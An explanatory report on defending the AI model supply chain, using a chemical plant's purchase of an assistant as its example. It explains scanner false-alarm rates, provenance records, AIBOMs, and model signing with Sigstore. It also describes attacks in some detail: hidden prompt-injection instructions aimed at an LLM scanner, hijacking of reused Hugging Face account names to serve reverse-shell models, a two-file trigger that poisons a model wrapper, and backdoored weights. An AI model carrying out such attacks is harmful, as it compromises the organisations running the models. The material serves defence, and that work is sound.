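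On 959 benign and 92 malicious files, DITTO with its standard language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missed no malicious files and raised about seven false alarms per run (0.7%). In some of these false alarms, the verdict was "likely malicious" even though there was nothing wrong according to the written reasoning. Results vary with the language model used. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, all of them obvious demonstrations, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide instructions to the language model inside the file. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but one is too few to rely on.

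### False alarms among 10,000 models and among ten

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. On the shared test set, ModelScan wrongly flagged 16 of 252 benign files and caught 75 of 84 malicious ones. At those rates, most of a scanner's alerts would be false if 41 in 105,000 models were malicious, as in the Hugging Face scan.

| | Calculation | 10,000 models | Ten models a year |
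|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | models × 41/105,000 | 3.9 | 0.0039 |
| False alarms | benign models × 16/252 | 635 | 0.63 |
| True finds | malicious models × 75/84 | 3.5 | 0.0035 |

Scanning 10,000 models would mean investigating about 638 alarms to find three or four malicious models, or about one for every 180 alarms.

The calculation rests on three doubtful assumptions: that models on the hub resemble the 252 benign test files, that the 41 were the only malicious ones, and that the scanner does as well on real uploads as in the test. The four static scanners together raised only 565 alarms on 10,000 real models, so 635 is probably too high for one scanner. It could be too low for a collection of only pickle files, since Qin and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 28.7% for PickleScan on such a collection. The count of 41 malicious models is probably too low, since ModelShield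 missed three of the eight in the separate check. ModelScan caught only 12 of the 41 real uploads, which would reduce the true finds to about one. The general result still holds, because 557 of the 565 alarms on real models were false.

The chemical plant admits ten models a year. Under these assumptions, the chance that any one alarm is correct stays the same, but the plant has far fewer alarms to check. It can expect about two false alarms every three years, so an engineer can spend a day on each and ask the vendor for an explanation. The plant could also use a stricter tool such as PickleBall, which would block about two benign models a year at its measured rate, and ask the vendor to supply those models in safetensors format. It should scan each package when it arrives, well before the yearly maintenance stop, because an alarm during the stop could delay installation until the next one.

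If 41 in 105,000 models are malicious, the plant would receive one about every 250 years. But that rate mostly reflects researchers uploading demonstrations, and it leaves out attacks through a compromised vendor.

### What a clean scan justifies believing

A clean result should reassure a buyer more when the scanner has higher recall. Before any scan, the chance that a model is malicious is about one in 2,560 at the Hugging Face rate. If the scanner catches 75 of 84 malicious files, the chance for a model that passes is about one in 22,000. If it catches only 12 of 41, the chance is about one in 3,400, which is little better than with no scan. The lower figure may somewhat understate ModelScan's recall, because nine of the 41 models are identified in their names as ModelScan bypasses. But a serious attacker can download a free scanner and keep changing the file until it passes.

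A clean static scan suggests that the parts of the file the scanner could open do not use the functions it looks for. A clean run in isolation suggests that the model did nothing recognisably harmful on that machine, with that input, while it was being recorded. Both conclusions apply only to the exact file tested, so the buyer should keep the result with the file's digest, the scanner's version and the date. Stored models are worth scanning again after a scanner update, because the new version may recognise an attack that the old one missed.

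Both kinds of check miss some of the attacks in circulation. The Windows program that Düzgün found behind the weights of two GGUF models does nothing while the model loads, and ModelShield does not support the GGUF format. A poisoned chat template may only change the text that the model receives, which involves no suspicious system call. These tools also cannot detect a backdoor trained into the weights. If the chemical plant's package passes a static scan and a recorded test run, the plant can reasonably expect that loading it will not run a known kind of attack on the server, but neither check shows whether the control code that the assistant writes is safe.

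## Records of a model's origin: provenance statements and bills of materials

A scan result applies to one exact file and does not show who made the file or what went into it. The chemical plant's package could pass every scan and still contain a different base model from the one the vendor advertises. To rule that out, the plant needs records from the people who made each part and a reason to trust those records.

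### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, treats each of these records as a claim by a named party. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts the claims into three kinds. Software suppliers already make the first two, and CoSAI added the third to help buyers understand how a model behaves.

| Kind of claim | Form | Example from the vendor | How the plant could catch a false one |
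|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | model X has this digest | "the adapter's digest is `7c1e…`" | compute the digest again |
| Provenance | process P made model X from inputs I | "we trained the adapter on our own controller programs" | inspect the vendor's data and logs, if the vendor allows it |
| General property | model X has property P | "the assistant passed 188 of 200 pump-control tests" | repeat the tests |

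A signature ties each claim to the party who made it. The buyer decides whose claims to accept, checks the signature, and then takes the content as true. If a claim turns out to be false, the buyer trusts that party less. The method therefore works best with claimants who have something to lose, such as a vendor with a contract and other customers. It works less well with anonymous hub accounts, whose owners can start again under a new name.

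It also depends on someone detecting the lie. The plant can recompute a digest in minutes and repeat a test in days, but it would probably never discover on its own that the vendor had trained the adapter on code copied from a competitor. Provenance claims are the hardest of the three to refute, so it matters most who makes them.

CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at release, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. A claim signed only at publication would cover the altered file. Other parties, such as a laboratory that has tested the model, can add their own claims.

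### A provenance statement, field by field

A provenance statement usually has two layers. The outer layer identifies the files and follows in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software. The inner layer describes how the files were made and follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that uses "build" to mean any process that produces files.

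The example below shows how the vendor might record the fine-tuning job that produced its adapter. The values are invented, and the real format writes several of them as web-style identifiers.

| Field | Value for the adapter | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | `adapter.safetensors`, SHA-256 `7c1e…` | the exact file that the statement covers |
| `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 | the format of everything that follows |
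| `buildType` | LoRA fine-tune, version 3 | the process, with a link to its description |
| `externalParameters` | base model, training script, dataset | choices made by whoever started the job |
| `internalParameters` | machine type, driver version | settings made by the platform (optional) |
| `resolvedDependencies` | base weights `a40b…`, dataset `e19d…`, training library `52f7…` | the exact files that the job used |
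| `builder.id` | the vendor's training platform | who ran the job and recorded it |
| `metadata` | job 4471, 3 March 2026, 09:12 to 17:40 | helps an investigator find the logs |
| `byproducts` | digest of the training log | evidence for later |

The plant has to check the external parameters, because anyone allowed to start a job could have entered harmful values. SLSA advises rejecting a provenance statement that contains unexpected external parameters. The plant does not need to check the internal parameters, because it already trusts the platform that set them.

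SLSA defines a builder to include the hardware, the software and the people who run the service, so trusting a builder means trusting all of them. The plant should also accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. For example, it should accept GitHub's signature on a statement about GitHub's build service but reject a statement about Google's service signed by GitHub, even if the signature is valid.

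The weak point for models is `resolvedDependencies`. Even the highest SLSA level requires only a best effort to complete this list, so an adapter's provenance statement could omit a dataset or the base model. That level does require external parameters to be complete, so a vendor can give the plant a more reliable record by making the base model an external parameter of the job and listing its digest in `resolvedDependencies`.

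### Why a digest is better evidence than a name

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* makes the file's name optional and matches a statement to a file purely by digest. (If a statement lists digests from several hash functions, one match is enough, so the plant should accept only strong functions such as SHA-256.) Much software that downloads models does the reverse and relies on the name alone.

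On Hugging Face, a model's name combines its author's account name and a title, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register the account name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed how an attacker could exploit this in two situations. In the simpler one, the author has deleted the account and its models, so downloads fail until the attacker registers the account name and uploads a model with the old title.

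The other situation gives users no warning. An author transfers a model to a new owner, perhaps after a company takeover, and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the model's old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If an attacker registers the deleted account's name and uploads a model under the old model name, the redirection stops and those programs download the attacker's model.

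Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services offered Hugging Face models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. For each test, the researchers registered one of these abandoned account names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. Both services deployed the models, which gave the researchers access to the machines running them. On Vertex AI they reached a container with limited permissions, and they removed the malicious code afterwards.

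Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now searches its catalogue daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI users, but Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable names written into the code of thousands of open-source projects.

A vendor that had recorded the digest of its 16 GB file would notice the substitution at the next download. Pinning the exact revision gives similar protection, because the revision identifier is a digest and the impostor's repository would not contain that revision. Neither measure shows that the first download was genuine, so the vendor still needs the producer's digest for comparison.

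### What the SLSA levels guarantee

SLSA is now at version 1.2, which has separate tracks for building software and managing its source code. The Build track has four levels, which differ mainly in how hard the provenance is to forge.

| Level | What the producer must do | What a forger must do |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | nothing | nothing |
| Build L1 | supply provenance, possibly unsigned and incomplete | write a false record, which is trivial |
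| Build L2 | build on a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance | mount a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one |
| Build L3 | use a hardened platform where jobs cannot affect one another or reach the signing key | exploit a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

Level 3 provenance would help against attacks like the one on LiteLLM in March 2026, when attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions directly. The attackers could upload a package but could not easily obtain level 3 provenance for it from LiteLLM's own build platform, so a user who required that provenance would have had grounds to reject the malicious versions.

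SLSA's *Source* track covers what happens before the build. Level 1 requires a version control system, level 2 adds a preserved history that records each change, level 3 adds rules that the system enforces continuously, and level 4 adds approval of every change by two trusted people. For the vendor's assistant, this is useful for the training scripts, configuration and chat template, which reviewers can read, but a second reviewer can do little with a changed weights file.

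SLSA does not cover producers who set out to make malicious software, and its levels do not pass from one component to another. A vendor could train an adapter on a level 3 platform from a base model with no provenance, and the adapter would still be at level 3. A plant using both therefore has to ask about the provenance of each separately.

### Why training is harder to document than compiling

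Google (2023) proposed treating training as a build, so that producers could describe it with the same SLSA provenance as other software. The fields suit training well enough, but a sceptical buyer has far fewer ways to check what a producer enters in them for a model than for other software.

An auditor can often check a provenance statement for ordinary software by rebuilding the program from the same source and comparing digests, but no plant will repeat a training run on the scale of NVIDIA's. Even with the same data and machines, small differences in the order of calculations can change the final weights and therefore the digest. An auditor could retrain the vendor's small adapter, but would probably have to compare the two adapters' behaviour rather than their digests.

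A zero-knowledge proof can show that a training run happened as described without repeating the run or revealing the data, but it is extremely slow to produce. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites figures for logistic regression, one of the simplest predictive models, in which proving takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as training. One hour of training would therefore take about three weeks to nearly six months to prove. In proof-of-learning, which needs less computation, the trainer saves intermediate states and a checker repeats selected steps, but the same paper notes that attackers can subvert this method.

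The paper presents trusted hardware, which protects a running program even from the machine's operating system, as more practical. *Sentry* (2025) describes Atlas, a system that runs its recording program inside such hardware during training. This makes it harder for someone who controls the machine to falsify the record, but the data that enters the training pipeline may still be bad.

Producers also have reasons to keep their data secret. For example, the vendor's controller programs may belong partly to its customers. The vendor can publish the dataset's digest without the data, which commits it to one specific dataset that an auditor could examine later. The plant cannot learn what the dataset contains from the digest alone. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) discusses cryptographic protocols that certify statistical properties of training data without revealing examples. With these,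 a vendor might show what share of its programs came from chemical plants, for instance, but not that the programs were of good quality.

Some records are missing because nobody kept them. Google Cloud observes that training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* mentions using a model to reconstruct missing provenance, but warns that the model may invent a plausible history. A blank entry would be more useful to the plant than an invented one.

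Every fine-tune or conversion creates new files with new digests. If the vendor quantizes the 16 GB base model to about 4 GB so that it fits on the plant's server, the producer's statement no longer matches any file that the plant receives. The vendor has to issue another statement, with the 16 GB file as an input and the 4 GB file as the subject. The plant can follow the chain of statements backwards as long as each input digest matches the subject of an earlier statement, so a single undocumented conversion breaks the chain.

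### A gate that checks the claims

Records are of little use if nobody checks them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every model must pass before training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate requires two sets of claims, all tied to the digest of the exact file.

The training claims cover the data, the code, the software environment, the main training settings, the hardware, and the training run, including its times and logs. The release claims cover the model's identity, its file format, any code in the package, scan results, test results, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access. The producer would issue the training claims as signed in-toto statements and the release claims as a bill of materials with the scan reports attached.

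The gate checks the file format, enforces safe loading, verifies any signatures and provenance, and runs static scanners. It can also use behaviour records from a test run, if the organisation has the tools to make them. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and writes a machine-readable record of the reasons.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a public-hub model that has no identified signer and uses a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists possible fixes, such as repackaging the weights in a safe format. If a test run then shows the model trying to contact an outside address, the gate blocks it. Quarantine is a sensible response to missing evidence, since many harmless models have no signed provenance and developers would look for a way around a gate that blocked them all.

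Nobody has yet tested the design, and the four-page paper contains only a plan for an evaluation. Tan and colleagues intend to test the gate on a compromised software package, known malicious models and models with backdoors. They will measure delays, false alarms and how often the quarantine records contain useful advice. They plan to report coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so the false-alarm figures will matter just as much. Tan and colleagues also accept that a subtle backdoor could get through.

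### Bills of materials for AI

A provenance statement describes one job, whereas a bill of materials lists everything in the finished product. Software companies already produce software bills of materials (SBOMs) so that customers can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, which record similar information in different ways.

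| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | component of type `machine-learning-model` | `AIPackage` |
| Digest | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Parent model | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` | `descendantOf` relationship |
| Training data | `datasets` in the model card | `trainedOn` relationship to a dataset |
| Test results | `performanceMetrics` in the model card | `metric` |
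| Known limits | `technicalLimitations` in the model card | `limitation` |

The formats have fields for this information, but a valid file can leave most of them empty. In guidance published on 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) tried to define the minimum contents of a useful AIBOM. According to OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*, these fall into seven groups: the bill itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, properties of the whole system, and performance measures.

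The guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), so the plant will get these details only if it asks for them in the contract or a law requires them. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The G7 elements add to the general minimum for any SBOM, which governments have since revised. CISA published its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) on 29 July, with agencies from many other countries as co-authors. It replaces the US list from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. A vendor that prepared its documents in the spring may therefore have used the 2021 list.

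Hub metadata suggests that many AIBOMs are likely to be incomplete. Wei and colleagues could not trace a parent for most Hugging Face models, and a tool that fills in an AIBOM from the hub's pages cannot list a parent that nobody declared.

It helps if the AIBOM shows where each entry came from. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that produces CycloneDX files for running AI services. The tool marks each entry as declared by somebody, inferred from evidence, or unresolved, and adds a pointer to the evidence. A short AIBOM for the vendor's assistant could use the same labels:

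| Component | Maker | Digest | Made from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights, 16 GB | producer on the hub | `a40b…` | undisclosed training data | declared |
| Adapter, 100 MB | vendor | `7c1e…` | base weights `a40b…`, dataset `e19d…` | declared |
| Tokenizer | producer on the hub | `91d2…` | unknown | declared |
| Chat template | vendor | `c86f…` | producer's template `0be3…` | declared |
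| Configuration | producer on the hub | `38aa…` | unknown | declared |
| Inference server | open-source project | `d5a7…` | its own SBOM | inferred from installed files |
| Fine-tuning dataset | vendor | `e19d…` | customer and in-house programs | declared, contents secret |
| Base model's training data | unknown | none | unknown | unresolved |

The plant receives the first six components and can check their digests itself. The fourth row shows that the vendor edited the chat template, so a reviewer should compare the two versions. If someone later finds a backdoor in base weights `a40b…`, the plant can search its records for that digest and know within minutes that the assistant is affected. However, the AIBOM is not evidence that the assistant is safe, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating any of these records as such evidence.

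### How flagged models spread

A search by digest or parent matters only if problem models have descendants in use. Nguyen, Le and Babar measured this in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026). They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, mainly for file formats or model features that can run code. They then searched for these models in GitHub, software packages, Hugging Face web applications, and the parent tags on Hugging Face model pages.

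Only 136 of the flagged models (0.8%) had served as a base for other models, but they had 419 direct descendants with a total of 22,963 downloads. Protect AI had also flagged 43 of these descendants. Of the flagged models, 3,765 had a declared parent, and for 57 of them the parent was also flagged.

A few families account for much of the spread. YOLO11, the image-recognition model, has 100 of the 419 descendants. A small text classifier, `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, has 24, but they account for more than half of the downloads. Only four of the 24 had changed to the safetensors format. No scanner had examined most of the family, so the count of 43 descendants with the same problem is probably too low.

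"Vulnerable" in the title means only that Protect AI had flagged the model. Qin and colleagues showed that YOLO11 uses a function on many scanners' lists for an ordinary purpose, so its flag may be a false alarm. A flag for a risky format also may not apply to a model fine-tuned from the flagged one, because saving the new weights as safetensors removes that danger, although a backdoor in the weights could survive the change of format.

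Developers used the flagged models directly much more often than they derived other models from them. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 GitHub repositories, although the most frequently mentioned one is a dummy that Hugging Face made for software tests. They also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that use flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of the model's digest or provenance. The method finds common patterns, so it could miss checks made by a few careful projects or in a separate installation script. The result is still good evidence that developers rarely make such checks where their code loads a model.

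Both sets of figures are probably underestimates, because parent tags are incomplete and a GitHub search does not cover private code, which includes most industrial software.

### Inferring descent when records are missing

When the vendor delivers the original base weights with a separate adapter, the digest of those weights identifies the base model. If the vendor merges the adapter into the weights or quantizes them, the digest no longer matches. The model's weights and outputs still resemble those of the base model, and a statistical test can be used to check for that resemblance.

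One way to check a model's claimed parent is to give both models the same prompts and count how often they choose the same next word. Suppose unrelated models agree on 370 to 430 of 1,000 prompts, and the vendor's model agrees with its claimed parent on 710. A shared origin is then the most likely explanation, though a model can also come to resemble another by training on its output. Heavy fine-tuning can lower the agreement and hide a real parent.

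A test has more evidence if it also examines the weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a test that uses the weights of both models and a set of probe examples related to the fine-tuning data. The claimant submits these to a trusted authority, which runs the test. The authority may not be able to confirm that the submitted examples were used in training, but the test performed about as well with substitutes on similar subjects. The vendor could therefore keep its controller programs secret and let the authority choose other control code. The vendor would still have to hand over the weights, so a plant that only has access to a cloud service could not use the test.

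Before relying on any such test, the plant should ask how often the test links unrelated models and how often it misses real descendants, measured on models of similar size and purpose. Even a low rate of false links makes an unknown parent hard to find. If a test wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, comparing the vendor's model with all 61,386 base models in the family tree by Wei and colleagues would produce about 614 false parents. Checking a single parent named by the vendor would carry only a 1% chance of a false link, so the plant should get the vendor to name the base model before anyone runs the test.

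## How a model is signed and what the signature proves

The vendor's records help the chemical plant only if they come from the vendor and describe the files on the technician's drive. The vendor can show both by signing the whole package. The usual format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any format and size. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains a free OMS tool called `model-signing`.

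### From a folder of files to one signature

The tool first computes a digest of every file in the model's folder. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, it uses SHA-256 unless the signer chooses another hash function, and it skips files that belong to the version control system Git. If it finds a symbolic link (a file that only points to another file), it stops with an error unless the signer has allowed such links.

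For the vendor's assistant, the result is a manifest with five entries (the sizes of the small files are invented):

| File | Size | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| `adapter.safetensors` | 100 MB | `7c1e…` |
| `base.safetensors` | 16 GB | `a40b…` |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 10 KB | `c86f…` |
| `config.json` | 2 KB | `38aa…` |
| `tokenizer.json` | 16 MB | `91d2…` |

The vendor signs this list once instead of signing the five files separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that with separate signatures, people could mix signed files that were never meant to work together. For example, an attacker could pair last year's chat template with this year's adapter, and both signatures would still be valid.

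The tool then computes a root digest, a single value that stands for the whole package. It puts the root digest and the manifest into an in-toto statement, which has the same outer layer as a provenance statement. The root digest is the subject, and the manifest and hashing settings go in the part called the predicate. (The tool's README describes the files themselves as the subjects, so anyone writing their own checker should follow the code.)

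| Value | Formula |
|---|---|
| Digest of file *i* | *dᵢ* = SHA-256(contents of file *i*) |
| Root digest | *R* = SHA-256(*d₁* ‖ *d₂* ‖ … ‖ *dₙ*), with the files in order of name |
| Signed message | *m* = "DSSEv1" ‖ length of *t* ‖ *t* ‖ length of *s* ‖ *s*, with a space between the parts |
| Signature | *σ* = Sign(private key, *m*) |

Here ‖ means "followed by", *s* is the in-toto statement as text, and *t* is a label for the type of document. If the vendor's statement is 1,200 bytes long, the signed message begins `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1200`, and the statement follows. The label stops an attacker from passing off the signature as one for a different type of document. The lengths show where each part ends, so nobody can move text from one part to another without changing the signed message.

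The root digest covers only the contents of the files, while the signature also covers their names, because they are in the statement. The root digest also depends on the settings, so two people who leave out different files will get different root digests for the same weights. A bill of materials that identifies a model by its root digest should therefore give the settings too.

The tool puts the statement and signature in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). It then adds the material needed to check the signature, such as a public key or certificates, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle, named `model.sig` by default. This is a detached signature, meaning it is stored beside the model and changes none of its files. CoSAI recommends detached signatures because storing signatures inside models would mean adapting every model format, and the number of formats keeps growing.

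Hashing takes up most of the time. Gan and Ghodsi report in *Sentry* that an 8.6 GB model took up to 26 seconds to hash on a workstation processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, about 330 MB per second, the vendor's 16 GB base model would take 48 seconds. If the plant's server reads from an old hard disk at 150 MB per second, the same file takes at least 107 seconds with any hash function. The tool can also split large files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel, which is faster but makes the signature file longer.

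### What the plant checks

To verify the package, the plant's technician runs the tool on the folder and the signature file. Li (2025) traces the steps through the tool's source code in *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*. The tool opens the bundle, checks the signature on the statement, and reads the manifest and settings. It then hashes the files again, compares each digest with the manifest, and checks the root digest.

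The technician also has to specify whose signature to accept, because a stranger's signature can be mathematically valid. Sigstore's *model_signing* has defaults for hashing and signing but none for verification, since no sensible default exists.

With Sigstore's own method of signing, an identity consists of an account name and the login service that confirms it. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to accept only one IBM email address, confirmed by IBM's login service. Both parts matter because a different service might let someone else register the same address. In Li's example, verification fails if the user names Google as the login service for a signature made through GitHub.

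The following table shows which check would catch each change to the vendor's package.

| Change | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| An attacker replaces the adapter | its digest differs from the manifest |
| Someone edits the chat template | its digest differs from the manifest |
| Someone deletes the configuration file | a listed file is missing |
| An attacker adds a Python file | the folder contains an unlisted file |
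| An attacker replaces the adapter and corrects its digest in the manifest | the signature does not fit the changed statement |
| An attacker replaces the adapter and signs everything again | the signer is not the vendor |
| An attacker substitutes the vendor's previous release with its own signature | none |

The last row matters if the vendor has fixed a fault since the previous release. The old package is still genuine, so the plant has to compare the package's root digest with the one the vendor gives for the current version.

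The verification tool can itself fail, so it is worth testing before use. Sigstore's *Releases* records that version 1.0 of the tool reported success on the command line even when verification had failed. An automatic gate that relied on this result would have admitted altered models. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. Red Hat demonstrates a simple test in which it deletes the configuration file from a signed model, runs the check again and gets an error. The plant can do the same with a copy of its package after every tool update.

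### Long-lived keys, company certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the vendor choose how to prove its identity. The simplest way is to create a key pair, keep the private key for years and give the public key to each customer. The plant needs only the public key, a small file, to check signatures, and no outside company is involved. But anyone who steals the private key can sign models as the vendor until every customer stops accepting the public key. The vendor can reduce this risk by keeping the private key in a security device that signs without releasing it. The tool has supported such devices since version 1.1.0.

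If the vendor has a company certificate from an authority that the plant already trusts, it can replace its signing key without sending every customer a new public key. Many industrial companies already manage certificates for other equipment and could use the same system for models. However, the signing key is still long-lived and can leak.

Sigstore's usual method avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an account from Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated build job identifies itself. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signing in a transparency log, and the bundle includes proof of the entry, so the plant can still verify the signature years after the certificate has expired.

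An attacker who takes over the vendor's account or build job can also obtain a valid certificate. The transparency log makes the false signature visible to anyone who looks, but doesn't prevent it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. If the vendor never looks, the log helps only after someone has noticed the attack another way. The public log also reveals who signed something and when. Companies that don't want to disclose this can use the tool with a private Sigstore system.

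| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | simple, needs no outside service | a thief can sign until customers reject the key |
| Company certificate | the vendor can change keys without contacting every plant | the signing key can still leak |
| Sigstore certificate | no lasting key to steal, and a public record of each signature | depends on login accounts and on someone watching the log |

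The vendor can combine signing methods because all three produce the same kind of bundle. For example, it could check a Sigstore signature on the base model and sign its own package with a company certificate. That seems a reasonable choice for selling to isolated plants, because a company certificate fits what the plants already use, and the vendor's internet-connected build machines can use Sigstore's services more easily than the plants can.

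### Files that the signature does not cover

A signature protects only the files in the manifest, and the signer decides which files to leave out. The tool's developers intended exclusions for files such as a README, which do not affect the model. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer left out, and the tool can skip them during verification.

This is convenient but can leave important files unprotected. If the vendor leaves out the chat template because some customers like to adjust it, an attacker could rewrite the template and the plant's check would still succeed. The tool also has an option, `ignore_unsigned_files`, that accepts extra files in the folder, including the added Python file in the table. The plant should read the list of ignored files and refuse any package that leaves out code, templates or configuration.

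Other files are stored outside the model's folder. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied the wrapper (the program that prepares the model's input and tidies its output) and the configuration data it reads. They built an attack that changes the output after the model has produced it, so the weights stay exactly as their producer released them.

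The attack splits its trigger between two files. The wrapper contains a piece of text called the marker. The configuration file contains two digests, one made from the marker with a secret key and the other from the wrapper's whole text, ignoring comments and spacing. When the wrapper runs, it recomputes both digests. If both match, it changes the model's answer, for instance by adding a notice. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged. A reviewer who looks only at the configuration file sees two meaningless digests, and the marker in the wrapper looks harmless.

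Arif and colleagues tried this on fifteen models, and the trigger worked as designed every time. In their main test of five recent models, the changed output was visible in 91% to 100% of cases before any defence. When they simulated a company that signs the weights and software packages but not the wrapper or configuration, the attack still succeeded in 75% to 82% of cases.

The fall from the first range to the second is puzzling, because a signature that doesn't cover the altered files should have no effect on them. Arif and colleagues attribute values below 100% to how programs display and read the answers and to filtering by defences, but signing doesn't filter anything. The figures are therefore good evidence that the attack survives partial signing, but not that partial signing weakens it.

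Signing the wrapper and configuration as well would stop the attack "by construction", because any change to them would make verification fail. This conclusion follows from how signatures work, not from a measurement. It also assumes that the attacker is not the signer, since a dishonest developer could sign the poisoned wrapper along with everything else.

The attack is also limited in practice because the secret key is not in the published files, so the attacker has to get it onto the victim's machine, for example through a configuration setting. Someone able to do that may have easier ways to cause harm. A simpler attack could avoid this limit by hiding an ordinary condition in the wrapper instead of using a key, but a reviewer would be more likely to notice it.

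Performance tests might not reveal such a change. On six benchmarks of classification, reasoning and questions about images, accuracy with the altered wrapper stayed within two percentage points of the original. The added delay averaged less than 0.5%. The payloads were mild, such as notices and changed formatting, so the experiment doesn't show how well a harmful change would stay hidden.

In the vendor's assistant, the wrapper might be a script that formats the model's text as controller code. If an attacker changed the script so that it removed a line that stops a pump from that code, the signature on the five model files would still be valid. The vendor should therefore include the script in the signed package or separately sign the software that contains it. Arif and colleagues also propose checking the wrapper against a trusted digest each time it runs and recording the result. This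 works only if the plant has a clean copy to compare with.

### Checking once and loading later

Verification shows that the files were correct when the tool read them. If the technician checks the package in March and the server loads it in June, someone could have changed it in between. CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after download and, ideally, again just before loading it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) adds other times to check, including when someone uploads the model to a hub or uses it to build another model.

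A second check adds little time for the plant, since hashing takes 48 seconds and the server may restart only a few times a year. The server reads the files once to hash them and again to load the model, which leaves a brief gap in which an attacker could change them. Keeping the files on read-only storage makes this much harder.

The delay matters more to companies that load models many times a day, and Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry for them. Sentry computes digests on the graphics processor (GPU) after the weights reach its memory, so it checks the copy the model will use. It can also work with systems that load weights directly from storage to the GPU, which a check on the main processor cannot do.

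Standard hashing works through a file from beginning to end, which wastes a GPU's ability to do thousands of calculations at once. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks in parallel. It then combines the digests in pairs, repeating until only one is left, to form a Merkle tree. The final digest goes into a signed statement like the one in OMS.

The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as Sigstore's method running on the CPU. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that the CPU computes slowly. With SHA-256, the usual choice, it was at most 30 times as fast on the main test GPU and about 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU. For the largest model (8.6 GB), it needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory, while a simpler version that first copied all the weights into one block needed another 8.6 GB. Signing a single digest took about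 9 milliseconds.

Sentry can also check training data, using a type of digest that can be added up in any order. This suits training, where software shuffles the examples and often mixes several sources. With small batches, authentication took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare a set of images, compared with 41% on the main processor. For a set of texts, the share fell from 76% to 5%. However, Sentry can compare the total with the signed value only after reading the whole dataset. If the vendor's dataset contained altered programs, the vendor's adapter would already have trained on them once before the check failed, and the vendor would have to discard that training.

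Sentry seems more useful for the vendor than for the plant. It supports only NVIDIA GPUs, and the tests included no model as large as the vendor's. Its model digest covers the weights in memory, so the plant would still need an ordinary check for the chat template and configuration. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running Sentry is secure, since malware controlling it could falsely report a successful check.

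### A dishonest or careless signer

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the vendor's key or account signed these exact files. The vendor may have signed the model without testing it or without knowing that an attacker had altered it, and the signature is valid even if the weights contain a backdoor.

In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers put their code into the company's build system, and SolarWinds then signed the infected program as part of its normal release. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, but it better illustrates the risk of a compromised build system. Short-lived certificates would not have helped, because SolarWinds itself was signing. For the vendor's assistant, the security of the training and build machines therefore matters as much as the security of the key.

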